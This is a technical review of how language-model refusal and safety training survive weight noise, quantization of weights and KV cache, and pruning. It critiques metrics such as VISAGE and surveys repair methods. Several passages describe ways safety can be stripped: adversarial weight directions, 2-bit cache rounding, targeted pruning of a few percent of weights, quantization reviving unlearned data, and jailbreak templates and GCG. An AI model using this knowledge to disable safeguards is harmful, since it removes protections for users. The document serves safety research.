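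Larger models seem to have wider basins. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 than in the 7-billion version. Chen and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen2.5 and found hardly any basin at 0.5 billion weights, a clear one at 7 billion, and one nearly twice as wide at 32 billion. Peng's group measured noise relative to the size of each layer and Chen's group measured it in absolute terms, so the choice of unit probably doesn't explain the trend. Neither group tested a model near the size of the largest commercial ones.

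### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarize a basin in one number, which they call VISAGE. If S(α) is the ASR in percent at dose α, and S_max is its highest possible value, 100, then:

VISAGE = average of [S_max − S(α)] over α between −0.5 and 0.5, counting only doses where S(α) < S_max

A higher VISAGE score means a safer neighborhood around the original weights. The researchers computed it along eight random directions for LLaMA2, found that the average of three was close to the average of all eight, and used three from then on. LLaMA3 scored 90.4, LLaMA2 85.3 and Mistral 82.0. The LLaMA3 score was measured with LLaMA2's system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Vicuna scored 73.3 in one of the paper's tables and 77.4 in another. That gap is larger than the one between LLaMA2 and Mistral, so small differences in score probably mean little.

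An average over doses also hides the two quantities that describe a degradation curve, its tolerance and its transition width. Suppose model C has an ASR of zero until α reaches 0.25 in either direction, and 99 percent beyond that. Model D's ASR rises linearly from zero at α = 0 to 99 percent at 0.5. Both score 50.5, but C has a tolerance of 0.25 and a transition width of zero, while D has a tolerance of 0.05 and a width of 0.40.

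The condition at the end of the formula can also raise a model's score when the model gets slightly worse. If C's ASR jumped to 100 percent instead of 99, every dose beyond the cliff would drop out of the average, and C's score would rise from 50.5 to 100. LLaMA2's published score suggests that such exclusions matter in practice. Doses beyond 0.4, where its text becomes incoherent, make up a fifth of the range, so the score could not exceed 80 if they all counted as 100 percent ASR.

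In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat VISAGE as a measure of the basin's volume, but it can't measure volume if the formula leaves out the doses where safety has failed completely. They averaged over 100 directions and got 78.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 67.7 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. These scores don't show which model has the larger basin, because they chose the range of doses separately for each model.

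A low score can also come from a model that was unsafe before anyone damaged it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared four fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which scored between 21.1 and 56.1. The best version had almost no successful attacks before any noise was added and also degraded more slowly as the noise grew, so its score reflects both advantages. The system prompt can also change the score. An earlier Mistral model scored 74.1 with its default prompt and 20.8 with none, using the same weights.

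*Aligned but Fragile* measures how much the loss from safety training rises on average at one stated noise size. This loss is a continuous number that is low when the model responds as trained, so the measure can detect weakening on the floor of a basin, where no answer has changed yet. The study also reports that light noise in the weights can substantially raise ASR, and its test models include Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had the highest VISAGE score in 2024. The two results are compatible if the noise reached past the edge of the basin, but checking that would require both noise sizes in the same unit.

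### Width in different directions

Random directions all give much the same curve. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, looked at two that are not random. The alignment direction runs from a model's weights before safety training to its weights afterwards. The harmful direction is the one in which fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights. For each, they measured the largest change that left the model within a safety threshold, which is a form of tolerance:

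| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a "narrow safety basin" and describe movement at right angles to the alignment direction as the source of danger. That description is too broad, because models tolerate movement in random directions well, and in a space with billions of dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to any given one. The random directions they tested had a cosine similarity of about 0.0085 with the alignment direction, an angle of 89.5 degrees. The harmful direction must be dangerous for some more specific reason.

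In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found related evidence in a LLaMA-2 model they had safety-trained themselves. Small changes to its weights easily degraded safety. When they moved the weights further along the strongest components of the safety-training update, without any new training, the model ended up in a flatter region, where small changes affected safety less. Safety training may therefore leave a model close to the point where it loses safe behavior, and moving its weights further in the same direction may make that behavior more robust.

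Chen and colleagues used an optimizer to find the weight change of a given length that did the most damage. Along that direction, every capability they tested, including safety, collapsed at the smallest change they tried, so no basin was visible.

A formula in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) helps to explain how the same model can be so tough and so fragile. Close to the trained weights, the safety loss L rises roughly with the square of the distance moved, and the curvature λ sets how fast. If the model counts as safe while its loss stays below a threshold τ, then any change is safe as long as it is no longer than:

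δ = √(2(τ − L) / λ_max)

where λ_max is the curvature in the steepest direction. A random change meets the average curvature instead, which can be far smaller. Suppose that 1,000 out of 7 billion independent directions have curvature λ_max and the rest are flat. The average is then one seven-millionth of λ_max. Since tolerance varies with one over the square root of curvature, the model withstands a random change about 2,600 times as long as the worst one. The approximation holds only near the trained weights, so it can't describe the cliff itself.

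### A guarantee from Gaussian noise

Despite this gap, Chen and colleagues use a model's tolerance to random noise to derive a limit on the damage from weight changes in any direction. They take randomized smoothing, a technique for proving that image classifiers withstand small changes to a picture, and apply it to weights instead of inputs.

Let G(θ) be the average safety score, between 0 and 1, of many copies of a model, each with fresh Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of size σ added to every weight. The copies form a cloud around θ. If someone moves the weights to θ′, the cloud moves too, but after a short move the old and new clouds largely overlap. Many of the same damaged models are about as likely in both, so the two averages cannot differ much. The exact bound is:

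G(θ′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(G(θ)) − distance / σ)

Φ is the bell-curve share from the margin model, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and the distance is the length of the move from θ to θ′. If the noisy copies score 0.9 on average, a move of length σ cannot bring the average below 0.61, and a move of 2σ cannot bring it below 0.24. The bound holds for a move in any direction and from any cause, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the model perfectly. The guaranteed distance grows in proportion to the amount of noise the model withstands.

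The guarantee covers only the average over noisy copies. A developer who wanted its protection would have to add noise to the model before using it and accept any resulting loss of performance. The fine-tuned model without noise could in principle score below that average if scores drop only in a small region around its weights. The bound also applies only to the score on one benchmark, so it doesn't guarantee safe behavior on a particular request or on requests unlike those in the test. Finally, it requires a limit on how far the weights will move, which no developer can enforce after publishing them.

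The guaranteed distance is tiny in practice. Chen and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 under random noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.003, although their appendix gives σ as 0.03 in one place. At σ = 0.003, noise on 7 billion weights has a total length of about 251, some 25,000 times the guaranteed distance they list, which is 0.01. Every fine-tuning run they measured moved the weights farther than 0.01. The smallest move was 0.071, from training on harmful data, and an ordinary run on general instructions moved the weights by 3.14.

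Chen and colleagues also propose a looser rule, that random noise does at least as much harm as benign fine-tuning that moves the weights the same distance, because benign training is meant to improve the model. This is a conjecture, and their plots show limits to it. The basin was as wide in the direction of further training on data like the original as it was in random directions, but it was narrower and sharper in the direction of training on a different kind of data. Fine-tuning can be pictured as movement out of the basin in a direction that isn't random.

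Random directions are therefore a good test of typical damage, meaning damage unrelated to where safety sits in the model. Rounding errors from quantization may come close to this. A few directions are enough because nearly all of them give the same result. Chen and colleagues could state with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of random directions left Qwen's safety score unchanged at one of the noise sizes they tried. Sampling more directions would make that estimate more precise but would almost certainly never find the worst direction. In the example with 1,000 steep directions, a random change of length 251 moves the model only about 0.09 along all of them combined, while an optimizer or a fine-tuning run on harmful data can move the model entirely along them.

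## Quantization

Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, writes that almost every language model with a broad audience is quantized, yet developers evaluate the full-precision version and rarely recheck the compressed one. The effect on refusal depends on what they round. Storing the weights in 4 bits usually raises or lowers refusal rates by a few percentage points, whereas coarsely rounding the KV cache can destroy refusal behavior.

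### How rounding works

An uncompressed model typically stores each number in 16 bits. To store a group of numbers in b bits each, a quantizer divides the range between the smallest and the largest into equal steps and moves every number to the nearest step mark:

step = (largest − smallest) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Rounding moves each number by at most about half a step, where a step is the gap between neighboring allowed values. If the original numbers are spread evenly across each gap, the variance of the rounding error is step²/12.

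| Bits | Steps in the range | Step as a share of the range | Noise variance (4 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 0.4% | 0.003 |
| 6 | 63 | 1.6% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 31 | 3.2% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 15 | 6.7% | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 14.3% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 25 |

The largest number in a group determines the step for the whole group. This is a problem because a few channels (fixed positions in a model's lists of activations) have far larger ranges than the rest. Suppose one such outlier channel runs from −10 to 10 and the others from −0.5 to 0.5. With 4 bits and one shared step, the step is 1.33, which is wider than the whole range of an ordinary channel, so rounding erases nearly all the information in the ordinary channels. Giving each channel its own step reduces an ordinary channel's step to 0.067, but uses some extra memory because the quantizer must store a scale for each channel. As a compromise,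 many quantizers use one scale for each group of, say, 64 neighboring numbers.

Quantization uses the same arithmetic for weights and for the cache, but it rounds the weights only once, so those errors are the same for every prompt. The cache holds the "keys" and "values" that attention heads compute from earlier tokens, so its errors depend on the text. The cache also grows with the length of a conversation, so companies that serve long conversations want to compress it.

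### Safety with 4-bit weights

The largest of the recent comparisons found little harm at 4 bits. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They used six temperature settings from 0 to 1.0, which control how randomly a model picks each token. Six judge models scored about 322,000 responses. In seven of the nine models, the attack success rate (ASR) at 4 bits was no higher than the original's. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, whose ASR rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent.

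Prasad and Pal found that rounding and high temperature mostly did not amplify each other. An index of their combined effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where positive values mean that the two together did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. Temperature had a larger effect on consistency. At a temperature of 1.0, the rate at which decisions changed reached 53.0 percent in vulnerable models, even where the average ASR changed only modestly.

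Other audits found larger losses. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes one of them, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), in which some formats changed the refusal rate by up to 57 percentage points. These were 2-bit and 3-bit files and two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, that use sample text to choose the rounded values. A popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points.

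Quantization can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests while barely changing its accuracy. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) used GPTQ to quantize five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, three of them adapted to medicine, and then sent each model 450 harmful medical requests. Quantizing to 8 bits had little effect. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B refused 30.7 percent of the requests, down from 37.3 percent, while its score on a medical exam fell only from 29.7 to 29.2 percent. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often than before quantization.

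Twagirayezu and Mitra conclude that Qwen complied with about one in six requests that it would otherwise have refused. That figure is based on the net change, from about 168 refusals to 138. More than 30 refusals may have disappeared, with new ones partly offsetting the loss. Qwen initially refused little more than a third of these requests, so many of its decisions were probably close enough for a small disturbance to change them.

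When Agnihotri and colleagues rounded Qwen3-4B's weights to 4 bits, the model complied with 53.7 percent of requests to deceive, up from 42.7 percent, and with 19.0 percent of generally harmful requests, up from 14.7 percent. It still followed explicit harmless instructions almost as well as before. Each test had 300 prompts. Rounding to 8 bits raised compliance with deceptive requests by 4.3 points, so a difference of that size may mean little, but the rise at 4 bits was much larger, at 11 points. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the deception test is more sensitive because its requests are subtler and often morally gray.

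The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to fare much worse. At 4 bits, the judge counted it as fulfilling 77.6 percent of harmful requests, up from 56.7 percent. But some of this apparent loss of safety was a loss of coherence, since the share of repetitive replies rose from 3 to 42 percent. In one, the model responded to a request for an insult by repeatedly stating that it was not "insinuating" anyone.

### Comparing rounding with other damage of the same size

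Kaya asked whether such shifts come from the specific errors that rounding introduces or whether any disturbance of the same size would cause them. The study covered three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights and used 8-bit rounding as a baseline, since it should change nothing important. This rounding barely affected the probabilities the models gave to ordinary text, but at most 35 percent of their replies stayed word-for-word the same, and a judge model's verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts. The verdict changes nearly canceled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by about one percentage point. Because a changed verdict on one prompt is poor evidence of damage, Kaya relies on net shifts.

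At 4 bits, one of the three models produced harmful content more often and another refused more often. In the "forced start" test, Kaya fixed the first eight tokens of each reply so that it began compliantly, and the model wrote the rest. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2 percent of 562 requests at 4 bits, compared with 18.0 percent at full precision. By Kaya's own labels for a sample of replies, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). In the "free start" test, models wrote their entire replies to 400 jailbreak prompts. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of them at 4 bits, down from 45.0 percent. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.

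To find out where these shifts came from, Kaya made altered copies of the two models. Let W be the original weights and E the rounding error, so that the 4-bit model is W + E. The "mirror" copy is W − E, in which every weight moves as far in the opposite direction. Three "shuffled" copies rearrange the error values within each group of 64 weights. Three more copies replace E with Gaussian noise of the same overall size. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful or compliant replies.

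| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, default method | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror of the 4-bit error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The shifts in the random copies averaged close to zero. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift in both models, though neither reversed shift was statistically significant on its own. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific pattern of the rounding error. If the models tended to become more or less compliant under any disturbance, the random copies and the reversed-error copy would have shifted in the same direction as the 4-bit model.

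This doesn't show that rounding is worse than noise in general. Llama's six random copies shifted by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real 4-bit model's shift is a little less than two standard deviations from their average, so it could be an unusually large result from the same distribution. The study attributes to quantization a repeatable shift in one compressed version of a model, and nothing Kaya measured predicted the shift's direction. Other 4-bit methods make different errors and produce different shifts in the table, which may be why audits disagree even about the same model.

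Kaya also multiplied the error by factors from −1, which reverses it, to 2. The rate of harmful or compliant replies changed almost linearly, rising 4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen and falling 7.2 in Llama. Doubling the error makes it about as large as the error from 3-bit rounding, whose steps are 15/7 as wide. Over this range, the rate never changed suddenly, but even small errors affected it. Half the real error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant, while its likelihood scores changed so little that a routine quality check would probably miss the damage. The flat floor of the safety basin was found using blatantly harmful requests, which intact models refuse firmly. Kaya's prompts often drew mixed responses even before rounding, so small errors could change the outcome.

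### Collapse when the cache is rounded

Xu and colleagues tested eleven models with between 3.8 and 72 billion weights. They left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache, with a separate scale for each token. A classifier called WildGuard then labeled every reply as refusal or compliance. Their main measure, ConditionalFlip, is the share of the original model's refusals that rounding turns into compliance:

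ConditionalFlip = prompts refused at 16 bits but answered at b bits / prompts refused at 16 bits

The table shows it for the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench.

| Model | Refused at 16 bits | Lost at 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
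| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |

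All eleven models lost at least half their refusals at 2 bits, but they began to fail at very different precisions. Qwen-2.5-7B was the most fragile, and Xu and colleagues place the onset of its failure at 6 bits. Gemma barely changed until 3 bits, then lost nearly all its refusals at 2. Mixtral declined more slowly at first but also collapsed at 2 bits. Size seems to help, since the 72-billion-weight Qwen easily withstood 3 bits, but it collapsed just as completely at 2.

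Mistral-7B is the paper's main example of silent failure. At 4 bits it lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose only 3 percent, so an operator monitoring text quality would see nothing wrong. However, that measure, ConditionalFlip, counts only lost refusals. Mistral lost about 50 of its 328 original refusals but also began refusing about 44 requests it had previously answered, so its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1 to 61.9 percent. At 3 bits the rate was slightly higher than before quantization. Mistral's individual decisions became unstable, which matters to anyone relying on a particular refusal, but the model hardly became less safe overall.

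Gemma's overall refusal rate, in contrast, fell from 98.3 percent at 3 bits to 8.1 percent at 2. This collapse wasn't specific to safety, since Gemma's perplexity also rose more than 300-fold at 2 bits. Qwen-2.5-7B's results are harder to interpret. With a 4-bit cache, it refused only 10 percent of AdvBench's harmful requests but 97 percent of the harmless requests in another test, and its perplexity was nearly 7,000 times the original. WildGuard may have labeled broken text differently depending on the prompt. However, when two people labeled 200 replies from four models without knowing which model or precision each came from, WildGuard's labels matched their final labels 94 percent of the time. The two people followed rules that counted gibberish as refusal.

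The problem also appears in software that companies use to serve models. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used serving program, with two 8-bit formats called FP8. FP8 stores each number as a power of two multiplied by a short fraction, so its steps are unequal, unlike those described above. The e5m2 format keeps two bits for the fraction, so rounding can change a value by up to about 11 percent. With it, the model lost 30 of its 99 refusals. With e4m3, which keeps three bits, it lost 7. Ordinary 8-bit rounding with equal steps caused a loss of only 0.2 percent in the larger test, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to the damage. This check covered 100 prompts and one model, the most fragile of the eleven.

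### Per-Channel Reduction

Why should Qwen fail at 6 bits and Gemma only at 2? Xu and colleagues propose that it depends on whether refusal relies on ordinary channels or outlier channels. To test a model, they round the cache of one layer at a time and find the layer where rounding removes the most refusals. In that layer they compare the loss with one shared step to the loss when every channel has its own. Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) is the share of the loss that separate steps prevent:

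PCR = 1 − (loss with separate steps / loss with a shared step)

Rounding only the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B to 3 bits with a shared step removes 68.8 percent of its refusals. Separate steps would recover 54.5 percent of that loss (the PCR), leaving about 31 percent of the original refusals lost. Gemma's PCR is 100 percent, so separate steps would recover its entire loss.

If a channel's range is R_c and the largest range in the layer is R, giving the channel its own quantization step reduces its squared error by a fraction 1 − (R_c/R)². This removes 99 percent of the squared error in a channel whose range is a tenth of R, but none in the channel with the largest range.

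The paper describes three ways for refusal to fail. In "outlier-crushes-safety," refusal relies on ordinary channels, and a shared step sized for the outliers is too coarse to preserve those channels. PCR is high in this case, and finer scaling should fix the problem. In "outlier-as-safety," refusal relies on the outliers themselves, so finer scaling can't help and the critical layers need more bits. In "multi-layer dilution," many layers each contribute a little damage, so repairing one layer isn't enough. The evidence for outlier-as-safety is thin, because none of the eleven models had a low PCR, which Xu and colleagues define as under 30 percent. The lowest value was 50 percent.

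The simplest repair, Group-64, gives each group of 64 channels its own scale and uses about 3 percent more memory. It cut Gemma's loss at 2 bits from 91.8 to 2.7 percent. It did almost nothing for Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, but keeping that model's first two layers at 16 bits cut the loss from 90.3 to 1.9 percent and used 7 percent more memory. Phi-3.5-mini needed 15 layers at 16 bits, which used 47 percent more memory. In the eight models with a substantial loss, the chosen repair prevented 52 to 98 percent of it. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of computing time per model. It also led to the right repair for OLMo-2, a model from a family that was not used to develop the method.

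PCR is better at identifying a useful kind of repair than at predicting how much it will help. KIVI, an existing quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale, prevented 97 percent of the loss at 2 bits in Mistral-Small (PCR 75 percent) but only 22 percent in DeepSeek (PCR 87.5 percent). The choice of repair also involved some judgment. The paper's short rule prescribes Group-64 plus some 16-bit layers for models with a high PCR and many sensitive layers, yet the paper uses Group-64 alone for Mistral-7B and Mixtral.

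In Yi-1.5-9B, rounding any one of the 48 layers to 3 bits removed at most 23.5 percent of refusals, but rounding the first ten together removed 73.5 percent. Refusal in this model is spread across layers, but the layers don't seem to act as backups for one another.

### How sharp the transitions are

Xu and colleagues call these collapses sharp phase transitions. For Gemma, the claim depends on two neighboring measurements, at 3 bits and 2 bits, and a smooth curve can pass through both. Moving from 3 bits to 2 is a large increase in dose, since it multiplies the step by 7/3 and, in theory, the noise variance by about 5.4. If the margin model's shift toward compliance grows in proportion to the step, and margins vary across prompts by about a fifth of their average, the model loses 0.8 percent of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8 percent at 2. It would lose a tenth of its refusals when the step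 is 20 percent of the range and nine tenths when it is 33 percent. The transition width would then be about two thirds of the tolerance, which is not very sharp.

Finer measurements elsewhere in the study suggest that the loss is gradual. Qwen-2.5-7B passed 59.9 percent of an instruction-following test at 8 bits, 31.1 percent at 7 and 16.8 percent at 6. The drop would look sudden without the 7-bit score, which Xu and colleagues added. On a small set of direct harmful requests, the same model lost none of its refusals at 8 bits, 28 percent at 6 and 83 percent at 5.

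The choice of prompts also changes the shape of the curve. On AdvBench, Qwen-2.5-72B lost 0.2 percent of its refusals at 4 bits, 1.2 percent at 3 and 98.4 percent at 2. On HarmBench, where it refused only two thirds of the requests before quantization, the losses were 1.4, 14.5 and 91.6 percent. The collapse therefore looks sudden partly because the model refuses the test requests by similarly large margins. Stronger instructions can also delay the losses. A safety-focused system prompt cut DeepSeek's loss at 3 bits from 51.6 to 11.1 percent, but at 2 bits it increased the loss in four of nine models.

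In Gemma, the measured mean squared rounding error rose only 2.2-fold between 3 bits and 2, well below the theoretical 5.4-fold, perhaps because an error can't grow much larger than the variation it erases. The transition therefore looks steeper when judged by measured error. But KIVI, also at 2 bits, cut Gemma's lost refusals from 91.8 to 2.9 percent while lowering the error only from 0.82 to 0.68. In Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, KIVI reduced the loss from 90.3 to 13.8 percent even though it increased the total error. Total error is evidently a poor measure of dose for refusal, because where the error falls matters more. Kaya's results for weights lead to the same conclusion.

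A fairer test of sharpness would use finer doses. A simulated quantizer isn't limited to whole bits, so researchers could try 7, 6 and 5 levels, which fall between the 8 levels of a 3-bit number and the 4 of a 2-bit number. They could also measure how far the compressed model's predictions diverge from the original's. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* fits the rate of changed decisions as a power of this divergence, and AWQ and GPTQ both came within half a percent of the fitted curves on average. But those decisions were not refusals, and in Kaya's study the loss of likelihood did not predict which models' refusals would shift.

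The distinction between gradual and sudden loss makes little practical difference to an operator who can choose only between 3 bits and 2. Gemma's scores at 3 bits show no sign of the loss at 2 bits, whatever the shape of the curve between them.

### When rounding undoes a small update

Rounding can also remove what a model learned most recently. Suppose a group of weights ranges from −0.7 to 0.8. At 4 bits, the representable values are 0.1 apart. If safety training moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the change is lost. At 8 bits, the representable values are about 0.006 apart, so rounding preserves the change.

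Rounding weights to the nearest 0.1 erases some updates and enlarges others. A weight that moves from 0.54 to 0.56, for example, is rounded to 0.6 instead of 0.5, which is five times the intended change. If weights are spread evenly between rounding levels, an update of 0.02 disappears from about 80 percent of them and grows fivefold in the other 20 percent. The average change is still 0.02, but whether the new behavior survives depends on how well it tolerates this uneven distribution.

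Unlearning, or training a model to forget particular information, seems especially vulnerable to quantization because developers usually try to change the rest of the model as little as possible. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cited in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), found that quantized models could again produce as much as 83 percent of the information they had supposedly forgotten.

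Refusal appears to withstand rounding better. Seven of the nine 4-bit models that Prasad and Pal tested had no increase in attack success rate, whereas most would have lost most of their refusals if rounding routinely erased safety training in this way. A model that passes a safety test only because of a small, late correction would be more at risk.

### Putting safety into the quantization objective

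An ordinary quantizer tries to preserve a model's numbers or its outputs on sample text. Nothing in that goal gives refusal special weight. Several recent methods change the goal or add a repair:

- *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* adds a safety term to the quantizer's objective. A contrastive loss generally rewards similarity to one example and difference from another. The natural pair here is the safety-trained model and a version without safety training.
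- *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) protects the weights that matter most for these behaviors. Its tests include 939 requests that a model should refuse, as well as harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic.
- *Q-realign* (2026) combines renewed safety training with the quantization step, so that developers don't need a separate repair afterward.
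- *Q-resafe* (2025) patches the safety of quantized models. In some of its tests, it collects 49 replies to each request under different sampling settings, which can reveal failures that a single reply would miss.

Protecting critical weights works only if the method finds the right ones, and a safety term protects only the behavior its training examples represent. Other abilities can also get worse. Twagirayezu and Mitra replaced the general text that GPTQ uses for calibration with questions from one medical exam. In Med42-8B, a medical model, accuracy on a different exam rose from 27 percent at full precision to 56 percent, while accuracy on the exam that supplied the questions fell from 61 to 27 percent. Their goal was to recover accuracy rather than refusal, but calibrating on safety examples could have the same effect. A developer who adds refusals to the objective would need to retest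 honesty, over-refusal and ordinary skills at the precision users will get.

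## Pruning

Pruning methods designed to preserve general performance do little harm to refusal when they remove a small part of the model, and more when they remove a larger part. Researchers can disable refusal by removing only 2 or 3 percent of the model if they target the weights it depends on.

### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, which overlooks small weights that multiply large activations. Wanda takes both into account. It runs sample text through the model and gives each weight a score:

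score = size of the weight × overall size of the activations it multiplies

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights first, while Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input activations, and deletes the lowest scores first. A weight of 0.1 with activations of size 20 scores 2, and a weight of 0.5 with activations of size 1 scores 0.5, so magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 weight first and Wanda would delete the 0.5 weight. Wanda and SparseGPT both use sample text, but SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Wanda, compares the three methods on LLaMA-7B. With half the weights deleted, the model's perplexity was 17.29 after magnitude pruning, 7.26 after Wanda and 7.22 after SparseGPT.

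None of these methods takes refusal into account. Given ordinary sample text, Wanda and SparseGPT keep the weights the model needs for ordinary text, so their damage isn't random, even though it doesn't target safety. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that pruning treats safety pathways as "low-importance redundancy" and removes them while leaving the model fluent. If so, ordinary pruning would harm refusal more than random deletion does.

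One comparison is evidence against this argument. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) removed channels from Llama-2-7B-chat at a pruning ratio of 30 percent and tested it with jailbreak prompts. The model refused 38 percent of the prompts when a standard method chose the channels and 32 percent when they were chosen at random. Ordinary pruning therefore doesn't seem to single out refusal, although the comparison doesn't rule out the argument, because random deletion also does more general damage.

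### Light pruning and jailbreaks

Light pruning can increase refusals. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) used Wanda to remove 10, 20 and 30 percent of the weights in the attention layers of three models with 7 billion weights each. The test prompts combined 225 harmful tasks with ten jailbreak templates, such as instructions to play an unscrupulous character. In LLaMA-2 Chat, the safest of the three, refusal rates rose by an average of 8.5 percent across five categories of harm. Refusal rates peaked at 20 percent pruning and fell below the original level at 30 percent. Vicuna 1.3 improved less, and Mistral Instruct v0.2, which initially refused least, hardly changed.

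Attention layers hold about a third of LLaMA-2's weights, so pruning 20 percent of the attention weights removes only about 6 percent of the model. Pruning the MLP layers, or all layers equally, produced less resistance to jailbreaks than pruning only the attention layers.

The table shows what LLaMA-2 lost in capability. Its first row comes from a second test, which put AdvBench requests into the jailbreak templates.

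| | Intact | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts not refused, out of 5,720 | 21 | 16 | 14 | 25 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48.3% | 48.1% | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.7% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Finding numbers in long documents (AltQA) | 52.2% | 52.6% | 52.0% | 48.7% |
| Perplexity | 6.94 | 7.02 | 7.16 | 7.26 |

The first row follows the same pattern as the main result, but its differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. A third test used GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply. It succeeded on 4 of 10 requests against the intact model, none at 30 percent pruning and 4 again at 40 percent. Hasan and colleagues report the result at 30 percent as statistically significant (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence, because a two-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09 and they made four such comparisons.

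### Better safety or weaker jailbreaks

Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain in refusals to regularization, meaning that pruning removes overly specific detail and helps the model handle unfamiliar prompts. They note that general performance barely fell. They also measured how much of the attention from words in the harmful task went to other words in that task rather than to the surrounding jailbreak. This share peaked at 20 percent pruning, as did refusals. The pruned model also gave jailbreak templates a higher perplexity than the original did, which they interpret as greater sensitivity to unnatural text.

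Higher perplexity also means that the model predicts the template less well, so it may follow it less well. The benchmarks don't settle this, because none tests whether a model can stay in character through long, strange instructions. But the gain in jailbreak resistance doesn't come from incomplete attempts to comply, since Hasan and colleagues counted those as successful jailbreaks. In their printed example, the pruned model began its reply under the character's name before refusing, so it had followed part of the template.

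The margin model offers a simpler explanation than regularization. If a jailbreak leaves the margin just below zero, almost any slight damage can restore the refusal, as small random changes to LLaMA2's weights seemed to do. Mistral may not have improved because the jailbreaks pushed its margins far below zero. Much of the early gain therefore probably comes from the jailbreaks working less well on the damaged model. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would help to check this. If the pruned model refused more of those too, it would not have become better at recognizing harm.

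### Heavier pruning

*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used four methods to prune Llama-2 and Tülu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights by 10 to 60 percent. The models' behavior began to differ clearly from the originals' at 40 percent, and perplexity rose sharply at 50 percent. The study measured toxic and biased text instead of refusal. After heavy magnitude pruning, toxicity scores fell almost to zero because the output was no longer language and the classifier rated it harmless. On multiple-choice tests of bias, where incoherent output can't mask bias, it stayed level or rose with most methods.

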